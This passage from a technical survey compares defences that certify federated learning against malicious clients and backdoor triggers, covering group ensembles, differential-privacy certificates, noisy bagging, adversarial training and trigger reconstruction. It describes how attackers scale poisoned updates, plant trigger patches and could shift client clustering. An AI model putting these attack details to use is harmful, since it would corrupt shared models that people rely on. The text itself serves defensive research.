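| Rounds of training per client | $\beta T$ | $\beta_e T_e$ | $kN\beta_e T_e/n$ |
| Models to store for prediction | 1 | $N$ | $N$ |
| Model runs per prediction | 1 | $N$ | $N$ |

In FLCert-D, each client downloads one model and uploads one update of the usual size per round, so communication is proportional to the number of training rounds and does not depend on the number of groups. Five hundred pairs of clients can train 500 models with the same total effort as 1,000 clients training one. The server also has no more updates to add up than it would for a single model, although it has to keep track of 500 models.

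Keeping the client cost equal restricts how the groups train. A server cannot pick 10% of a two-client group, so both clients must train in every round, and if each client is limited to 20 rounds, their model must be finished after 20 rounds. Cao and colleagues tested whether this restriction lowers certified accuracy on MNIST, with 100 of 1,000 clients malicious. FLCert-D reached 0.73 at the same client cost as ordinary federated learning, compared with a best of 0.74 at any client cost. The claim therefore holds for small images and small models.

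The two sides differ over whether to count the models trained or the work each client does. Under FLCert-D, each client contributes to only one model, so its work does not grow with the number of models. The critics have a stronger case against FLCert-P, the version that Fang and Chen had in mind, because a client's work does grow with that number. Even so, clients do no more work on average than under FLCert-D as long as $kN$ does not exceed $n$. With 1,000 clients and 500 random pairs, for example, clients belong to one group on average, but about 37% belong to none, and the ensemble learns nothing from their data.

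FLCert-P requires a lot of computation in a small federation. Cao and colleagues also used a dataset of human activities recorded from 30 people, each treated as a client. With 15 groups, which does not increase the clients' computation, FLCert-P could not certify anything. A calculation with groups of two clients shows why. If an error tolerance of 0.001 is divided among the six activities in the data, 15 unanimous votes prove only that the winner would have at least 56% of the ideal vote. A rival could have the other 44%, so the guaranteed lead is 12 points. A single malicious client belongs to 29 of the 435 possible pairs, or 6.7%, so certifying the result against one such client would require a lead of more than 13.3 points.

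FLCert-P did work on this dataset with 500 groups, but each client was in about 33 of them and had to do 33 times as much training and communication. The 30 clients form only 435 different pairs, so the server could instead train one model on each pair. Each client would then be in 29 groups, and the vote shares would have no sampling error. A unanimous vote would tolerate 8 malicious clients. FLCert-D, with 15 groups and each client in just one, tolerates 7 when its vote is unanimous. Training on every pair would therefore multiply each client's work by 29 to tolerate one more malicious client.

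The formulas also don't account for when clients are available. According to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, a given phone will probably take part only once in a training task, and other phones carry on in the next round. If only two phones share a model, no others can replace them, so both would have to stay available for 20 rounds to finish it. Hospitals can easily meet such a schedule, but phones would need much larger groups, which would leave fewer models to vote.

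### Every model has to be kept

Prediction always takes $N$ models, however little computation training requires. With the image classifier of 1.7 million weights from the first section, 500 models take up about 3.4 GB, and each input must pass through all of them. This is half as many passes as CRFL needs with 1,000 noisy copies. But CRFL can store one model and regenerate the noise, whereas the server in a group ensemble has to keep every model's weights because each model is trained separately.

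A data centre can easily run 500 small models, but on a phone that makes its own predictions this may be impractical, even if FLCert-D adds no overhead during training. Twenty models of the same size would be far more realistic, taking up 136 MB and needing 20 passes per input. Whether a phone can use FLCert-D therefore depends on how many groups a certificate needs.

### Choosing the number of groups

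Even when the vote is unanimous, FLCert-D needs about twice as many groups as malicious clients to certify a prediction. Certifying anything against 100 malicious clients out of 1,000 therefore takes at least 200 groups, with an average of at most five clients each. If the clients share MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, a group of five has 300 images and a group of two has 120. Smaller groups produce less accurate models, so increasing the number of groups reduces the ensemble's accuracy on clean inputs to some extent.

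Hashing also makes the groups uneven. If a plain hash function distributes 1,000 clients over 500 groups, about 68 groups will be empty and another 135 will have only one member. An empty group's vote is worthless because its model has no data to train on.

In *CARVY-FL*, Nakada, Nakamura and colleagues (2026) measured the trade-off for 100 clients. They first placed one client in each group so that none would be empty, then distributed the rest as FLCert-D does. Each client had 500 training images from only two of the ten classes. Besides MNIST, they used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. For each number of groups, they plotted certified accuracy against the number of malicious clients and calculated the area under the curve. Maintaining 100% certified accuracy over one more malicious client adds 100 to the area.

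| Groups | Average clients per group | Area on MNIST | Area on Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 47 | 40 |
| 5 | 20 | 221 | 167 |
| 10 | 10 | 335 | 255 |
| 14 | 7.1 | 403 | 300 |
| 20 | 5 | 413 | 301 |
| 25 | 4 | 372 | 276 |
| 50 | 2 | 245 | 207 |
| 100 | 1 | 19 | 18 |

With one group, which is ordinary federated learning, certified accuracy fell to almost zero with a single malicious client. With 100 groups there are many votes, but each model has seen only two classes and gets most test images wrong. The best number lies in between, and Nakada and colleagues chose 20, though their results for 14 are nearly the same. The values are averages of six trials, and on MNIST the area drops to 374 at 18 groups before rising again at 20, so differences of this size may be due to chance.

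Weak devices can benefit from this, because 14 models protect about as well as 20, and both protect better than 50. Adding models can increase the computation needed for each prediction and also weaken the guarantee. But the best number depends on the federation. With 1,000 clients split into 20 groups, the vote could never tolerate more than 10 malicious clients, however accurate the models were.

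FLCert-D needs two groups per malicious client, which becomes a serious problem in a very large federation. If 10,000 of a million phones (1%) are malicious, the server needs at least 20,000 models. FLCert-P can use fewer because its condition depends mainly on the proportion of malicious clients. With groups of 50 phones, 500 models are enough for a certificate, provided about 95% of them agree. At most 25,000 of the million phones would train. The attacker must not find out which ones before deciding which phones to compromise, since 500 well-chosen phones could corrupt every model.

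### When clients hold different kinds of data

In Nakada and colleagues' experiments, the 100 clients fell into five types of 20 clients each. One type had only the digits 0 and 1, the next only 2 and 3, and so on. This is an extreme case of non-IID data, meaning data whose distribution differs from client to client. FLCert-D uses a hash function to assign clients to groups regardless of their data. One group may receive clients of all five types while another receives three clients with the same two digits, and the second group's model can't recognise the other eight. The certified accuracy of FLCert-D therefore depended heavily on how the hash function grouped the clients. For MNIST with 50 training images per client and four malicious clients, the standard deviation of certified accuracy was about 10 percentage points over ten trials.

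Grouping similar clients together, a common remedy for non-IID data, makes the vote much less accurate. Nakada and colleagues used 20 groups of five identical clients, and accuracy fell to 26.7% without any attack. For a picture of a 2, only the four groups trained on 2s and 3s can predict the right digit. The other sixteen predict other digits, and if more than four of them predict the same one, the ensemble is wrong.

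CARVY-FL instead makes every group as varied as possible. Before the main training, each client trains the starting model for one pass over its data and sends the update to the server. The server sorts the updates into clusters, which should correspond to the types of data, and builds each group by taking one client from each cluster. With five clusters of 20, this gives 20 groups of five clients that together cover all ten classes.

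The following table gives the largest number of malicious clients at which certified accuracy was still above each level, for MNIST with 50 training images per client.

| Certified accuracy above | FLCert-D | CARVY-FL |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 5 |
| 60% | 3 | 9 |
| 40% | 4 | 9 |
| 20% | 5 | 9 |

Without malicious clients, the two methods were about equally accurate, at 89.7% for FLCert-D and 90.2% for CARVY-FL. CARVY-FL's better grouping mainly made the votes more one-sided. It tolerates nine malicious clients, which is close to the most that 20 groups can tolerate, and it uses no more models than FLCert-D, so each prediction takes the same amount of computation. On Fashion-MNIST it also tolerated about twice as many malicious clients as FLCert-D.

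Sorting the clients into groups requires each client to make only one additional pass over its data, whereas training takes up to 200 passes on MNIST and 300 on Fashion-MNIST. SCAFFOLD, the algorithm that Nakada and colleagues used within the groups for both CARVY-FL and FLCert-D, adds a larger burden. To keep clients with different data from pulling the model in different directions, it sends a correction as large as the model along with the model, both to and from the clients. This roughly doubles the traffic compared with federated averaging.

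CARVY-FL's advantage over FLCert-D depends on groups large enough to hold every type of data. With 50 groups of two clients, its area under the curve on MNIST was 220, against 245 for FLCert-D, and with 80 groups it was 28 against 95. FLCert-D's random groups vary in size, so some probably still contained enough types to be useful. CARVY-FL's clustering can also merge different types by mistake. This happened on Fashion-MNIST with 50 or 500 images per client in one trial out of ten, and the server formed 25 groups instead of 20. Certified accuracy was lower in these trials than in the others, but still higher than under FLCert-D.

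A more basic weakness of CARVY-FL's certified figures is that malicious clients may be able to change the groups. The proof for FLCert-D works because a client's group depends only on its ID, so malicious clients cannot affect the composition of any other group. CARVY-FL forms its groups from what the clients send. Nakada and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious client can influence which cluster it ends up in. Because the server analyses all the updates together, one extreme update could also shift the boundaries between clusters and send honest clients to different groups. An attack could then change more votes than there are malicious clients. The published figures come from training runs without any malicious clients, so they are guarantees only if an attack would have left the groups unchanged.

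Nakada and colleagues also ran an actual backdoor attack. The malicious clients trained on images with a small square in the corner and the attacker's label, and scaled their updates to dominate their group. Against a single global model, one to three malicious clients succeeded nearly 100% of the time. On MNIST, CARVY-FL reduced the attack's success rate by about 15% compared with FLCert-D when there were six malicious clients, and by about 50% when there were eight. With ten or eleven, it sometimes did worse than FLCert-D. The researchers had placed each malicious client in a different CARVY-FL group, so ten of them controlled half of the 20 votes. FLCert-D's hash function put some of the ten in the same group, so on average they reached only 8.7 of the 20 groups.

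## Certificates from noisy or repeated training

Group ensembles limit the effect of a malicious client by keeping it out of the training of most models. *Differential privacy* can also produce a certificate that holds up to a given number of malicious clients, even though all clients train one shared model. Researchers developed it to protect people's data by limiting each participant's influence on the model, so that nobody can learn much about a participant from the finished model. The same limit reduces the damage a malicious client can do.

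### From privacy to a certificate

Private training includes random noise, so the same clients would produce a slightly different model each time. Let $\mathcal{M}(D)$ be the random model that results from the clients' data $D$, and let $D'$ be the same federation with one client changed. Training is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private at the level of clients if, for every set $E$ of possible models,

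$$\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D) \in E] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[\mathcal{M}(D') \in E] + \delta$$

The same must hold with $D$ and $D'$ exchanged. The number $\varepsilon$ is the *privacy budget*, and a smaller budget means stronger privacy. The term $\delta$ is a small extra probability that allows for rare exceptions.

For a given input, let $F_c$ be the model's confidence in label $c$, averaged over all possible training runs. If $\delta$ is zero, changing one client can multiply or divide $F_c$ by at most $e^{\varepsilon}$. Changing $m$ clients one at a time and applying the definition at each step gives a bound called *group privacy*, in which the factor grows to $e^{m\varepsilon}$ and $\delta$ grows to $\delta\,(e^{m\varepsilon}-1)/(e^{\varepsilon}-1)$.

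Suppose the winning label has an average confidence of 70% and the runner-up 10%, with $\varepsilon = 0.3$ and $\delta = 0$:

| Malicious clients | Winner has at least | Runner-up has at most |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70% | 10% |
| 1 | 51.9% | 13.5% |
| 2 | 38.4% | 18.2% |
| 3 | 28.5% | 24.6% |
| 4 | 21.1% | 33.2% |

The prediction is safe from three malicious clients but not from four. In general, it is safe as long as $m$ is smaller than

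$$K = \frac{1}{2\varepsilon}\,\ln\frac{F_A(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}{F_B(e^{\varepsilon}-1)+\delta}$$

where $A$ is the winner and $B$ the runner-up. In the example $K$ is 3.24. With a budget of 0.6 it would be 1.62, enough for only one malicious client.

### A test with 200 clients

Xie, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Unraveling the Connections between Privacy and Certified Robustness in Federated Learning*, proved and tested this formula. In each round, their server shortens every client's update to a maximum length $S$, sums the updates, adds normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma S$ to each weight of the sum, and divides by the number of clients. If a malicious client multiplies its update by 100, the server cuts it back to length $S$. CRFL's certificate has to assume a limit on such scaling, but it uses less noise on MNIST, 0.01 per weight against about 0.06 in the private training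 that certified the most clients.

The server has to shorten the updates itself, since a malicious client would skip this step. It therefore needs to see the individual updates, which ordinary secure aggregation hides.

The experiments used 200 clients for MNIST and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and 805 Twitter accounts for a collection of tweets. Most tasks had only two labels, such as zero and one or airplane and bird. Each round uses some of the privacy budget, and the models for these certificates trained for just three rounds on MNIST and the tweets, and one on CIFAR-10.

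The first three columns of the following table give Xie and colleagues' MNIST results, where $\delta$ was 0.0029. The last two columns apply their formula to an ideal input, on which every training run gives the winning class a confidence of 100%. These two columns show the largest number of malicious clients that any prediction could withstand, first with exact averages and then with averages estimated from 1,000 training runs at 99% confidence.

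| Noise level $\sigma$ | Privacy budget $\varepsilon$ | Accuracy without attack | Limit with exact averages | Limit with 1,000 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 0.28 | 72.8% | 8 | 5 |
| 2.3 | 0.42 | 89.2% | 6 | 3 |
| 1.8 | 0.63 | 97.4% | 4 | 2 |
| 1.5 | 0.87 | 98.9% | 3 | 1 |
| 1.0 | 1.85 | 99.6% | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 99.7% | 0 | 0 |

More noise raises the limit but lowers the models' accuracy and their confidence in their predictions. Xie and colleagues therefore got the best result at a budget of 0.63, with about four malicious clients out of 200. This figure does not account for sampling error.

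On harder tasks, the budget that certifies the most clients can make the model much less accurate. For CIFAR-10 that budget was 0.145, and accuracy fell from 81.9% to 64.4% on a task where guessing is right about half the time. Fewer clients were also certified as the clients' data became more non-IID, because the models became less confident.

Even these numbers may be too high. The privacy calculation uses $S$ as the maximum change one client can make to the sum of the updates. This is correct for a client that joins or leaves, but a client that replaces its honest update with one pointing the opposite way can change the sum by $2S$. If the replacement counts as one departure and one arrival, each malicious client requires two steps of group privacy, and the limits fall by about half.

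The guarantee also weakens quickly as the number of malicious clients grows. In a separate test on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.32, certified accuracy was 48.5% with two malicious clients, 21.9% with three, 0.4% with five and zero with ten. Yet with ten malicious clients, the model's measured accuracy stayed above 82% under four kinds of attack, compared with 85.2% without an attack. The accuracy of plain federated averaging fell to about 51% under the backdoor attack. Either the proof is too pessimistic or there are stronger attacks that Xie and colleagues did not try.

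They also prove a limit on the average success of an attack, measured by the model's loss on test images that carry the trigger and the attacker's label. A backdoor attacker wants this loss to be as small as possible. If $\delta$ is zero, $m$ malicious clients cannot reduce the expected loss below $e^{-m\varepsilon}$ times its value in a clean model. With a privacy budget $\varepsilon$ of 0.3, for example, two clients cannot reduce it below about 55% of that value. More privacy always tightens the factor in this guarantee, whereas too much noise eventually weakens the guarantee for individual predictions. However, a limit on the average loss does not show which predictions are safe.

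### The defence is cheap and the certificate is not

Private training takes little more computation than ordinary training. On the tweets, Xie and colleagues measured 6.11 seconds per round, compared with 6.06 without clipping and noise. Clients do the same work and send updates of the same size, but a model may need more rounds to reach a given accuracy because of the noise.

The certificate takes a lot of computation because $F_A$ and $F_B$ are averages over all possible training runs, which Xie and colleagues estimated by training the model 1,000 times. Computing the certificates from these models' predictions then takes 0.04 seconds. CRFL needs only one training run because it can draw a thousand noisy copies from the finished model.

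Xie and colleagues point out that the runs can be done in parallel on several graphics processors. This helps in a simulation, where one machine holds all the data. In a real federation the clients do the training, and adding processors at the server does not reduce their work. In the MNIST experiment, the server picked 20 of the 200 clients in each of three rounds, so each client trained in an average of 0.3 rounds per run, or 300 rounds over 1,000 runs. At Avent and colleagues' lower figure of 500 rounds per model, training 1,000 models on phones would take 500,000 rounds.

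The certificate applies to the averaged prediction, so the server must also keep and run all the models, as with a group ensemble. A server can instead use private training without certificates and keep a single model. That model may resist attacks well, but none of its individual predictions comes with a guarantee.

Repeated training also undermines the privacy that made the certificate possible. Every run uses the clients' data again, so the privacy budgets add up. A thousand runs with a budget of 0.63 each total 630, which gives no meaningful privacy protection. The robustness certificate remains valid because it depends only on the budget of one run. As a compromise, Xie and colleagues trained 70 models on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.145 each, or about 10 in total. They could certify predictions against up to four malicious clients, but only at a confidence level of 80%.

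### Poisoned examples and malicious clients

Differential privacy can also protect single training examples. Xie and colleagues tested this version with ten clients, as in a federation of a few organisations. Each client limits the influence of every example on its training and adds the noise itself. The certificate covers a certain number of poisoned examples, however they are spread across clients, provided that all clients run the prescribed training program. Like CRFL's certificate, it therefore applies when an organisation's data has been tampered with, but not when a client sends arbitrary updates.

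At a budget of about 0.4 on MNIST, the example-level version certified predictions against up to about 12 poisoned examples. The client-level version certified them against up to about five malicious clients, which Xie and colleagues equate with roughly 1,250 poisoned examples. An even split of MNIST's zeros and ones would give each of 200 clients about 63 images, so the total for five clients may be closer to 300. Either figure is far more poisoned data than the example-level guarantee covers.

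Certificates for central training, where one party holds all the data, also usually guarantee robustness up to a fixed number of poisoned examples. If 1,000 clients share MNIST's 60,000 training images equally, a certificate against 50 poisoned images does not cover even one malicious client, which can poison all 60 of its images. A certificate against 60 would be enough only if the client trains as instructed. If the client can send any update, its effect on the model may not match that of any set of 60 images. The shared model then carries that effect to the honest clients in the next round.

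*RAB* (2020), a central defence, trains each of its models on a freshly noised copy of the data. Its certificate covers poisoning only up to a limit on the total distance between the clean and the poisoned training set. If an attacker alters $m$ examples by a distance of $r$ each, the total is $r\sqrt{m}$. For example, turning one pixel from black to white is a change of size 1, and doing so in every image of the client with 60 images gives a total of about 7.7. The noise would have to be large compared with that total, and it would make the digits unrecognisable.

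RAB's training compute is proportional to the number of models. In a federation, a client that would train in 20 rounds for one model would train in 20,000 rounds for a thousand models and send a thousand times as much data.

RAB also offers some protection beyond its certificates. It correctly classified about 40% of the triggered MNIST and CIFAR-10 images that fooled an undefended model, and over 30% of those from ImageNette, a set of larger photographs. These results were comparable to those of methods that detect poisoned examples and remove them before training.

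### Sampling the data before adding noise

Rose and Oprea reduce the total distance by giving each model only a small random sample of the training data, called a bag. If 1% of the data is poisoned, a bag of 100 examples contains one poisoned example on average, however large the dataset is. They then add noise to the features and, if the attacker can also change labels, flip some labels at random. They also add noise to the test image to cover a trigger in it.

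Their proof uses *f-divergences*, a family of measures of how far apart two distributions are. The Kullback–Leibler divergence in CRFL's proof is one of them. The noise makes a clean and a poisoned bag hard to tell apart, and the more poisoned examples a bag contains, the easier it becomes. Rose and Oprea therefore bound the divergence separately for each possible number $s$ of poisoned examples and average the bounds. For bags of $k$ examples drawn with replacement from $n$, with $m$ of them poisoned, normal noise of level $\sigma$ and changes of size at most $r$,

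$$\tau = \sum_{s=0}^{k}\binom{k}{s}\left(\frac{m}{n}\right)^{s}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right)^{k-s}\,d\!\left(\frac{r\sqrt{s}}{\sigma}\right)$$

The function $d$ depends on the chosen divergence. The simplest choice is *total variation*, the largest difference between two distributions in the probability of any event. For total variation, $d(u) = 2\Phi(u/2)-1$, and no label's share of the vote can change by more than $\tau$. The winning label therefore cannot change if its lead exceeds $2\tau$.

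If bags hold 100 examples and 0.5% of the data is poisoned, about 39% of the bags contain at least one poisoned example. Earlier certificates for bagging without noise assume that the attacker controls the vote from each of these bags, so they require a lead of 79 percentage points. With a noise level of 0.5 and changes of size 1, $\tau$ is 0.285 and the required lead falls to 57 points. A vote of 70% against 10% therefore gets a certificate only with noise, assuming that noisy training produces the same vote.

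On MNIST images of ones and sevens, Rose and Oprea allowed the attacker to change training and test images by up to 1 each, but not the labels. With 2% of the training data poisoned, more than 45% of the test images were correctly classified and certified. RAB could certify almost no images when more than 0.5% of the training data was poisoned. There are about 13,000 training images of these two digits, so 2% is about 260 images, or the data of four clients out of 200.

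Noise helps only when the attacker makes small changes. For attacks on the training data alone, the MNIST certificates for changes of size 2 were almost the same as those from bagging without noise. The five-pixel plus sign is a larger change, with a size of 2.24. Label noise improved on plain bagging only in two-class tasks, since a training example has many pixels but only one label.

Rose and Oprea trained 10,000 models for MNIST and 1,000 for CIFAR-10, and they list the need for thousands of models as a limitation of their method. Each model trains on a small bag of examples, so it takes less computation to train than one of RAB's. But they drew the bags from a single pool of data, and the experiments involved no clients. In a federation, the images in a bag would be spread over many devices, and the server would have to trust each device to train only on its assigned examples.

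### Joining private training or partitions with noisy inputs

*Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, by Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues, combines guarantees for training and for prediction. For each random step, they calculate a *privacy profile*, which gives the smallest valid $\delta$ for every $\varepsilon$, and they then combine the profiles numerically. This gives a tighter guarantee than working with a single pair of $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$, and the steps may use different kinds of randomness.

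One of their combinations starts with a *partition ensemble*, which works like FLCert-D but divides the training examples, not the clients, into $N$ groups. At prediction, every vote comes from a randomly chosen model that classifies a freshly noised copy of the input. If an attacker changes $R$ training examples, at most $R$ of the models are compromised, so the combined profile is

$$\delta_c(\varepsilon) = \frac{R}{N} + \left(1-\frac{R}{N}\right)\delta_b(\varepsilon)$$

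where $\delta_b$ is the profile of the input noise. Setting $\varepsilon$ to zero gives a simple test: the winner's lead must exceed $2\delta_c(0)$. With 100 models, 10 poisoned examples and a trigger half as large as the noise level, the required lead is about 56 points. Poison alone would require 20, and the trigger alone about 39.

The other combination replaces the partitions with private training, which limits each example's influence and adds noise at every step, as in the example-level version of federated learning. Saxena and colleagues tested both combinations on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with ResNet18, a network of about 11 million weights pretrained on a large collection of photographs. They trained all the models centrally on NVIDIA A100 graphics processors, so these were not federated experiments either.

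The two combinations require very different amounts of computation. On MNIST, private training made eight passes over the data with 50 altered copies of each image, equivalent to 400 ordinary passes. Each partition model trained for at most 400 passes over only its own share of the data, so an entire ensemble of 100 to 200 models took at most the equivalent of 400 passes over the full dataset. By this count, one private model takes about as much computation as the whole ensemble, and a certificate for private training requires many such models. Saxena and colleagues consider this manageable because certification happens offline and often in parallel, but that would no longer be true if phones did the training.

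The partition formula should also work for FLCert-D's groups of clients, because its proof needs only a limit on how many of the $N$ models an attacker can compromise, and $R$ malicious clients can compromise at most $R$ groups. A federation could then certify the stop sign's classification against both a small sticker and poisoned training, without training any more models. Honest clients would add noise to their training images, which takes little computation, and the server would run models on many noisy copies of every input. But the sticker would have to be very faint. In one of their MNIST tests, Saxena and colleagues set both the noise level and the largest permitted change to the test image at 0.2, a fifth of the difference between a black pixel and a white one.

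## Adversarial training on the clients

Each certificate described so far needs many votes on every input. Adversarial training instead produces a single model that needs only one pass per input, and the clients do all the extra computation during training.

### One training step

Ordinary training looks for weights $\theta$ that make the loss $\mathcal{L}$, a measure of how wrong the model's answers are, small on the training examples. Adversarial training tries to make the loss small on the worst altered version of each example:

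$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\,\max_{|u_j|\le\epsilon}\; \mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+u),\,y\big)\Big]$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model, $x$ the input, $y$ its correct label and $u$ the alteration, which may change each pixel $j$ by at most $\epsilon$. *Adversarial training in communication constrained federated learning* (Shah, Dube and colleagues, 2021) sets $\epsilon$ to 8/255, about 3% of a pixel's range, for the colour photographs of CIFAR-10.

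For a neural network, finding the exact maximum is impractical, so the client searches for a harmful alteration step by step. It calculates how the loss depends on each pixel, moves every pixel a small distance $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any pixel that has gone beyond the limit:

$$u^{(s+1)} = \Pi_\epsilon\Big(u^{(s)} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{u}\,\mathcal{L}\big(f_\theta(x+u^{(s)}),\,y\big)\Big)$$

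where $\Pi_\epsilon$ stands for the pulling back. After $S$ of these steps, the client updates the weights once, using the altered images with their correct labels. Then it starts again with the next batch.

Each search step takes a forward pass through the model to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the loss's gradient with respect to the pixels. The weight update takes one more of each, so a batch needs $S+1$ forward-backward passes where ordinary training needs one. Shah and colleagues used $S = 10$, which takes 11 times the computation.

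Software can run slightly faster by skipping the weight gradients during the search, which does not need them. As a rule of thumb, the forward pass, propagating gradients back through the layers, and computing the weight gradients each take about the same time. An ordinary training step then takes three units of time and a search step takes two, so ten search steps and one weight update take 23 units, or about eight times as long as ordinary training.

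The objection to a heavy inner loop is therefore justified. A phone that used to train for one minute per round now needs eight to eleven minutes, and a server with a fixed round length may drop the phone. The phone still sends an update of the same size, and its memory use hardly changes because it works on the same batch repeatedly.

### Local passes, rounds and non-IID data

Adversarial training can also take more rounds. Shah and colleagues trained image classifiers with two, five or ten clients, all taking part in every round. In the non-IID version with five clients on CIFAR-10, each client held 92% of the images from two classes and 2% of those from each of the others. The table gives accuracy after adversarial training with one pass over each client's data per round, first on unaltered test images and then on altered ones.

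| Model and data | All data in one place | Five clients, similar data | Five clients, non-IID data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network-in-Network, CIFAR-10 | 75% / 42% | 74.5% / 42% | 67% / 36% |
| VGG-9, CIFAR-10 | 75% / 44% | 75% / 44% | 68.5% / 36% |
| Small network, EMNIST | 84.5% / 72% | 84% / 72% | 84% / 58% |

With ordinary training, accuracy on altered images was 0% in every case. Adversarial training raises that accuracy, but when all the data was in one place, it lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images by 13 to 16 percentage points.

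Splitting similar data among clients did almost no harm, but non-IID data reduced accuracy on altered images by 6 to 14 points. Shah and colleagues write that non-IID data also reduces accuracy on unaltered images much more than in ordinary training, but their figures support this only for VGG-9. Network-in-Network's accuracy fell 7.5 points with adversarial training and 8.5 without it.

They attribute the loss to *drift*, in which the clients' models become less alike between rounds. Non-IID data causes some drift in any federated training. Adversarial training adds to it because each client alters images using its own data and current model, so the clients increasingly train against different alterations.

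With Network-in-Network and five non-IID clients, ordinary training converged within 300 rounds, while adversarial training took about 800. At 11 times the computation per round, adversarial training requires about 29 times as much computation from each client in total. Each client also sends 2.7 times as much data because there are more rounds.

Clients need fewer rounds if they make more passes over their data in each round, but this makes their models drift further apart. With 20 passes per round, the model reached 67.1% accuracy on unaltered images and 27.8% on altered ones after 50 rounds. With 50 passes, it reached only 63.8% and 24.5%. With one pass per round, it eventually reached 67.5% and 36%.

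The harm from many local passes appears mainly late in training. Shah and colleagues' method, FedDynAT, therefore starts with many passes and reduces the number as training goes on. It reached 66.8% and 35.9% in 100 rounds instead of 800.

FedDynAT saves much less computation than communication. One of its schedules starts with 50 passes per round and halves the number every five rounds. If clients always make at least one pass, 100 rounds total nearly 600 passes, compared with 800 for the slow version. The reduced total still requires about 20 times the computation of ordinary training.

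FedDynAT also adds a penalty that keeps the clients' models close together. The penalty requires each client to upload a second number for every weight, which doubles the upload. It helped little with five clients, where plain averaging with the same kind of schedule reached 66.8% and 35% in 100 rounds. It helped somewhat more with ten clients.

Shah and colleagues concentrated on communication because they expected clients' hardware to keep getting faster. Daly and colleagues report that, for large models on phones, computation and memory have since become tighter limits than communication. *FedProphet* (2024) aims to reduce the memory that federated adversarial training needs by training the network in stages, a method called cascade learning. *Certified Federated Adversarial Training* (Zizzo, Rawat and colleagues, 2021) cites a result that a model can become robust even if some clients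 train normally. If so, the weakest phones could skip the search for adversarial examples.

### Altered inputs and planted backdoors

All this work makes a model resist altered test inputs, which is a different problem from backdoors. Someone who alters a test input looks for a weakness that honest training left in the model, whereas a backdoor attacker creates the weakness during training and already knows the trigger.

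Many triggers fall outside the limit $\epsilon$. A plus sign of five white pixels on a black background changes each of those pixels by the full range, while Shah and colleagues allowed changes of at most 0.3 on EMNIST. Other triggers, such as a racing stripe on a car, are already part of the original image. Malicious clients can also ignore the instruction to train adversarially.

A backdoor can survive adversarial training even when its trigger is within the limit on changes that clients train against. In one of Zizzo and colleagues' experiments on MNIST, that limit was 0.25 per pixel, and the attacker replaced the shared model with one that reacted to faint vertical stripes of size 0.1. On images altered using the usual step-by-step search, the backdoored model's accuracy was 94.1% and the honest model's was 92.0%. On unaltered images, both scored 98.8%. The standard test of adversarial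 robustness therefore did not reveal the backdoor.

Adversarial training provides no certificate against altered inputs or backdoors. The search for the worst alteration to an input may miss it, so a model that withstands every alteration found could still fail on another. The min-max objective also doesn't limit how far a malicious client's update can move the shared model, which leaves backdoors uncertified.

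### Certificates for altered inputs

Some federated methods certify predictions against altered inputs. *Certified Robustness in Federated Learning* (Alfarra, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) covers changes in pixel brightness, rotations and shifts. The clients train on randomly altered images instead of using adversarial training, so they don't have to search for harmful alterations. The certificate comes from input smoothing, which takes a vote over many noisy versions of a test input.

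This means training needs little computation, but certification needs a lot. Alfarra and colleagues used 100 altered copies of each test image to choose the label and another 100,000 to estimate that label's share of the vote. All their clients were honest. With 10 or 20 clients, federated training improved certified robustness by over 20% compared with each client training alone.

Input smoothing offers no protection if the model itself is poisoned. If a poisoned model classifies a stop sign with a sticker as a speed limit sign, the server could issue a valid certificate that rotating the picture slightly would not change this answer. *Certifiably-Robust Federated Adversarial Learning via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) combines input smoothing with federated adversarial training, and its certificates also cover only altered test inputs.

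Zizzo and colleagues use such certificates as an alarm during training. They consider rounds in which most of the selected clients are malicious, which makes median-based aggregation rules fail. In their tests, 175 of 500 clients were malicious and the server picked five at random per round, so at least three of the five would be malicious in about 23% of rounds.

After each round, the server tests the combined model on held-out images. It encloses all permitted alterations of an image in a geometric shape called a zonotope and computes the outputs the network could produce from any point in it. If every possible output gives the correct label the highest score, no permitted alteration can change the prediction. The server also calculates a worst-case loss from the zonotope. It discards the round if any accuracy score falls below 90% of its previous value or the worst-case loss changes by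 more than 10%.

On MNIST, the server could certify 91.4% of the images against changes of 0.1 for the honest model and none for the model with the striped backdoor. A valid certificate cannot cover a faint pattern that changes the image's label. On CIFAR-10, the certified share fell from 60% to 41% for changes of 1/255. The trigger had size 6/255, so these certificates did not cover it, but the drop was still a warning sign.

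This check does not prove that the training was free of poison. A bright sticker lies outside the certified range, so a model could pass the check and still react to one. The clients do all the adversarial training, and the server has additional work. Certifying one complex image can take a few seconds, so Zizzo and colleagues used only 100 CIFAR-10 images. At three seconds each, certifying them would add five minutes to every round.

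### Reconstructing the trigger

Adversarial training can target backdoors directly if clients search for a likely trigger. Zhang, Tao and colleagues (2022), in *FLIP*, have honest clients do this with the model they receive from the server, which may already contain a backdoor. A client looks for a pattern $\delta$ and a mask $m$, which determines where and how strongly the pattern covers the image:

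$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot\delta$$

The client adjusts a pattern and a mask until images stamped with the pattern get a chosen wrong label, while keeping the mask as small as possible. If the model has a backdoor, a small patch is enough to change the label. The client then stamps the pattern on its own images, keeps their correct labels and trains on them together with the clean images. This counteracts the malicious clients, who train the model to give triggered images the attacker's label.

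With ten classes, there are 90 ways to turn one label into another. To save time, a client first searches for one general trigger per target label, which takes ten searches, and stores the results to decide which pairs of labels to work on in later rounds. If the client has more than five images of each label in a pair, it searches in both directions. Otherwise, it searches in only one.

The finished model gives no answer if its confidence in the best label is below 0.3 for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, or below 0.4 for CIFAR-10. Zhang and colleagues tested FLIP with ten clients per round, four of them malicious in every round once the attack began. The table gives accuracy on clean images, followed by the attack success rate.

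| Data | No defence | FLIP without refusals | Full FLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
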